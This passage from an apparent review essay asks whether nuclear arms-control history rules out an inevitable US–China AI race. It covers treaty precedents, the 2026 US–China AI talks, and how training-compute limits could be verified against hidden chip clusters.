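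*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that much of this literature does not depend on the two technologies being alike, though critics often object that they are too different to compare. Some writers borrow a concept, such as deterrence, to describe how rivals behave. Others look for warnings in cases such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they expect rivals to react the same way to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

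Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so the sample leans towards writers who had already found the comparison useful. But the point about resemblance holds for the inevitability claim. The strong form of that claim is about great powers in general, so a nuclear treaty counts against it even if nuclear weapons barely resemble AI. Predicting an AI treaty requires a much closer resemblance.

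### Objections from the historical record

Sceptics can point out that successes like SALT I are exceptional, and Coe and Vaynman would agree. Their rarity supports the weak form of the inevitability claim, though not the strong form, and makes the timing of agreements worth studying.

Vaynman (2026) addresses that timing in *Enemies in Agreement*, finding that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreement between rivals possible. States that relied on an informal understanding may doubt it will survive, so they write it down and add light monitoring. States that had expected the other side to deceive them may begin to wonder whether it has changed, and take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 looks like an example of the second path. Soviet leaders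 had refused inspections at home for decades, but under Mikhail Gorbachev they admitted American inspectors to missile bases. Besides the superpowers, Vaynman studies India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt. If the finding is right, a long deadlock between two governments is weak evidence about what they will do after one of them changes.

A more awkward objection is that governments often sign these treaties in order to compete. *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces the motive back to the peace terms that ancient victors imposed on defeated enemies. It was also present in the naval agreements of the 1920s, in which Britain and the United States held Japan to six tons of warships for every ten of theirs. Maurer warns that anyone who treats arms control as purely cooperative will misjudge its effects. He also thinks people with different aims can back the same treaty partly because they have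 different timescales in mind. Supporters of disarmament may see it as the first step in a long programme, while people who want stability seek a permanent ban on a dangerous weapon.

This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the treaties as proof of goodwill, but Glaser's case against inevitability doesn't require goodwill. The treaties also show a drawback of such bargains, since the administration that signed SALT I went ahead with MIRVs, which the agreement didn't limit. An AI agreement on these terms would probably push competition into whatever it didn't cover.

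Some writers doubt that the precedent applies to AI, because the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, while a lead in AI might make one country invulnerable. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable, and that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

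The United States and the Soviet Union didn't need equal forces to reach an agreement. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons when it signed the test ban in 1963, but it was still vulnerable. According to Kissinger and Allison, American intelligence had estimated in 1962 that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

Katzke and Futerman imply that the same could be true of a country that was ahead in AI, since a rival might attack before the lead became decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues, in another of the works that Hatz covers, go further and propose a form of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power can sabotage the other's bid for dominance. This is a less reliable basis for restraint than nuclear retaliation. A submarine can fire its missiles after an attack, whereas sabotage works only if the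 rival notices the project in time and judges correctly how close it is to success. A government that was unsure might attack too early, which is why Katzke and Futerman list preventive attack among the dangers of a race. Judging by the Cold War, the parity objection is the most damaging of the four to any hope of repeating the superpowers' bargains, because both sides already had the bomb when they made them.

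Finally, rivals cheat on arms agreements. Analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank generally sceptical of arms control, have argued for years that Moscow breaks agreements when it suits Russian interests and that Washington puts itself at a disadvantage by keeping them. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one, and ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. Germany and Japan also cheated on their arms limits between the world wars.

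The two Soviet cases turned out very differently. American satellites found the radar in 1983, long before it could have contributed to a national missile defence, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later tore the radar down. The biological weapons convention had no inspection system and laboratories are easy to hide, so Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from defectors. This roughly fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which states gain from cheating when detection is poor. Detection isn't always enough to save a treaty, though. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. The warning came in time for the United States to respond, but Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty five years later.

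### US–Chinese talks on AI in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports former American officials' view that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may be so, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it discloses.

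The United States and China began talks on AI in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name, where Beijing wrote "AI".

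Neither government agreed to limit what it builds. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said during the September visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In a speech on 10 November, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to use the new channel to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

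The nearest Cold War precedent for the channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban. A hotline is much easier to agree on than a treaty, because neither side gives anything up or has to check the other's compliance. That also makes it weak evidence against the inevitability claim, since two countries can keep a hotline open without slowing their race.

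Trump and Xi went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would at least restrict how the two armed forces use AI, and it covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, Udinmwen observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Maas also warns that complex systems whose parts interact quickly are prone to what he calls "normal accidents", which no operator can reliably foresee or stop. He considers promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate for many military uses of AI.

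Bessent saw no conflict between the pledge and the race. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

Analysts expect modest results. Those cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the September summit but valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Before the summit, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers neither to expect a slowdown from the two leaders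 nor to rule one out. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists tariffs as the main unfinished business.

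## Where the comparison with AI fails: verification, dual use and private developers

An agreement on what the United States and China may build would need a way for each government to check on the other, which neither the alert channel nor the Shenzhen pledge has. Verifying SALT I was fairly simple, because American analysts could count Soviet silos in satellite photographs. Training an AI model is much harder to see. It occupies thousands of chips in a data centre for weeks or months, and the building looks the same from orbit whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

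### Checking a training run

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses a reference case to show what checking would involve. In this case, the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on certain types of chip, and they forbid any run of that size that is undeclared or unmonitored. The agreement does not cap capability, but it gives each country warning of what the other is about to train. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful.

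The monitors observe the use of chips. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computer clusters to reveal this use by keeping records that show any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive limited reports from these records and compare them with chip inventories. If they didn't match, the secretariat could ask for access to the site. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

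The declaration gives a rival advance notice of a large run, which is the purpose of the agreement. But records detailed enough to rule out cheating might also show how efficiently a laboratory uses its chips, or how much computing power the country could spare in a crisis. This is the transparency–security trade-off again, and Daley argues that in AI it reinforces itself. Withholding information leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI tools help inspectors catch cheating, but also help them infer other secrets from the same records.

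Daley compares this with the test-ban talks. The American figure of seven inspections a year and the Soviet figure of three were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. He also concedes that his case assumes both countries want warning. A country that expected a large lead in AI to last would have little reason to give any, which is another form of the parity objection.

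Negotiators have sometimes found ways to limit what inspectors learn. The INF Treaty of 1987 covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily lose track of. In the first round of talks, according to Coe and Vaynman, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it couldn't accept them itself because they would expose American stealth and radar technology. In the second round it proposed monitoring a single missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Americans accepted the risk that some cheating could still go undetected.

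Inspectors also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors did this by measuring neutrons. They point out that experts can repeat such a measurement and agree on the result, while no comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits what models can do. It matters less in Daley's case, where monitors need to know how much computation took place, because computation takes chips, electricity and time.

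### Counting chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made an early case that the physical side of AI would make it manageable. Nearly all countries tell inspectors where their nuclear power plants are, and the superpowers eventually told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so countries should be able to disclose where their data centres are too. Baker thought the main difficulties of checking AI chips could be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had overcome, provided that governments prepared. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them, and a modest first system that they could expand later. Nuclear inspections grew in this way, but at first IAEA inspectors concentrated on the plants that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb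 while under inspection.

Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent ways to check large-scale use of AI chips:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the connections between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

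The sensors, for example, would let inspectors estimate how much computing a data centre had done. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the declared work on secure computers to check the results, and add up the computing that all the declared work required. If the total fell well short of the estimate, the data centre had probably done undeclared work. Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but states could probably evade the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of research problems.

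All this helps only at data centres that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies hidden chips as the first point where enforcement would fail. New chips are fairly easy to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for producing them. Existing chips are harder to track. Working from public sources, the research group Epoch AI could match only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific data centres, though it looked only for large sites. It could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them.

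Large data centres are much easier to detect than small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container. If a government were hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

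Whether a hidden site matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The four proposals in their review that give a figure would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The table shows roughly how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit if every H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

| Limit on a training run (operations) | 1,000 hidden H100s | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
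|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |

A cheat could break the lowest limit in a month with a thousand chips, which satellites would probably miss, but would need a very large site or a very long time to break the highest. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so a treaty meant to restrict that capability would have to keep lowering its limit. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this would reduce the chance of detection even if inspectors were just as capable as before.

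Developers may also learn to train one model across many small clusters, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises as a problem for any rule that exempts small sites. Some countries may not need to train a model at all. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), the developer loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anyone who copies or steals the weights gets the model without a training run to declare, whereas a government that steals missile designs still has to build the missiles.

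*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty with the lowest of these limits, would have inspectors check that the code for training runs used only approved techniques. This is meant to cover better algorithms, which counting chips misses, but it would also mean showing inspectors some of a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Daley's warning that solving one verification problem can worsen another seems right here.

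Compute monitoring therefore looks most promising for very large training runs, as long as dangerous capabilities require them. This makes it a narrower and less permanent means of verification than the satellites used for SALT I.

### Military and civilian uses

An intercontinental missile has little use except in war, while the same AI model might help a hospital, a bank and an army. To test how much such overlap matters, Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on distinguishability and integration, the two properties they used to explain the NPT's inspections. Some technologies changed over time, so the study has 29 cases.

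| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States agreed limits with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. States often agreed limits, with restricted inspections or none. |
| **Low distinguishability** | 6 cases, including nuclear plants and chemical weapons. States agreed some limits, by keeping them narrow or accepting intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost all attempts at limits failed. |

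Missiles moved into the most favourable group shortly before SALT I. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme as for its missiles, so checking a missile freeze would have meant inspecting both programmes. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the two easier to tell apart, whether or not American satellites improved. If so, better cameras explain somewhat less of SALT I's success than Coe and Vaynman suggest.

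By contrast, the superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans couldn't find a way to prove that it wasn't one. Inspections might have helped, but they would also have exposed satellites that the American armed forces depended on. The two governments did agree on inspections for the INF Treaty during the same period.

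Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and an inspector who examined the code might learn about many other weapons and products that used it. They therefore expect limits on military AI to fail and suggest regulating what countries do with it, since others can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the system behind it. But other countries can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyber attack, but it would do little to reassure anyone worried about losing control of a superintelligence. Some rules on behaviour are also hard to check. The Shenzhen pledge requires a human to approve a strike, but an outsider may be unable to tell afterwards whether one did.

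The same difficulty arose between the world wars. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty saw no need for inspections because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Aircraft were harder to monitor, since factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on aircraft because they couldn't tell where the civilian industry ended. Inspectors could have made limits workable, since the Allies had separated military from civilian aviation in defeated Germany after 1919. France insisted on inspections, but Britain and the United States feared what inspectors might learn about their own defences.

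The superintelligence draft cites the 1922 naval treaty, which limited battleships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. Like battleships, the largest data centres are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. But the models they produce are more like the aircraft industry, because a government can quickly turn them to military use.

A treaty could restrict both military and civilian uses, so that no one would have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman observe in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. The economic cost would have been enormous. A limit on AI training runs would also apply to both uses, but it would cost much less if it covered only a few of the largest runs. This weakens Vaynman and Volpe's prediction, which mainly concerns limits on military AI. AI also wasn't among the 24 technologies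 in their study, though they applied their theory to it in the conclusion.

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, replies that distinguishability depends on the stage of development and that governments can improve it. A weapon reveals much more about its purpose than an algorithm, which reveals almost nothing. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin welcomed a 2009 American plan to use the Aegis missile defence system because it could stop shorter-range missiles but would do little against Russia's. Hickey therefore suggests limiting which weapons AI may control and banning particular abilities such as self-replication. Governments could also test each other's models under a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

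These proposals would probably work best for public models, which foreign experts can already test, and for large weapons. Hickey admits that an inspector would struggle to confirm which model was inside a weapon, because its owner could change the software after the visit. Limits on weapons would also do little to slow a race to build more capable general models, and the inevitability claim is mostly about that race.

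### When companies do the building

Hickey wrote his paper at OpenAI, a private company, and no one in an equivalent position could have written about the hydrogen bomb. The American and Soviet governments controlled their nuclear weapons programmes, so a treaty obliged them to restrain themselves. Private contractors built many American missiles, but they did so for the government, whereas AI companies earn most of their money from civilian customers. Fujimoto and Benz, following Kissinger and Allison, count private development among the reasons AI arms control will be difficult, since companies competing for the lead may give too little weight to national interests.

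The private development of AI makes less legal difference than it seems to, because governments bound by a treaty can impose its limits on companies. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, each government would promise not to let any organisation in its jurisdiction exceed the training limits. The laboratories and cloud providers that Daley discusses would also be subject to national law.

The political difference is larger. Baker and colleagues cite reporting from 2024 that technology lobbyists had turned Congress against strict safety rules by arguing that the rules would cost America its lead over China. AI companies could have the kind of influence that generals and weapons laboratories had in 1963, when Kennedy had to make concessions to win their support for the test ban. A president might find it harder to compensate a company for a model it could have sold worldwide.

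The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that industry can bargain over a treaty without stopping it. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and Vaynman and Volpe found that companies had pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets. The convention still took effect in 1997. But chemical weapons had only a minor role in most armed forces, so governments lost fairly little by giving them up. AI matters to both armed forces and companies, and both might resist inspections.

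Recent events in the United States suggest that a government can control AI companies when it wants to. In early June 2026, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) criticised a new executive order for creating a system of AI oversight without making it mandatory. About a week later, the government ordered a halt to foreign use of two Anthropic models (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The Commerce Department used export controls to force their withdrawal, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system.

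The withdrawal is good evidence that private ownership would not prevent the United States from carrying out a treaty, but weaker evidence that the government is ready to do so. Officials applied a power designed to keep technology away from foreigners to finished models, whereas Daley's agreement would require control over training and some disclosure to China. As of October, the administration hadn't published its framework, and Conner lists as an open question whether companies may share their models with other governments at all.

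Companies have also begun to sign international declarations. On 9 November 2026, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The signatories promise to work towards a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks (Élysée 2026, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

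So three of the leading American developers accepted a declaration that their own government did not. Signing committed them to little, however. The Paris Call sets no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak. Companies might be much less willing to sign an agreement that stopped them from training their next model.
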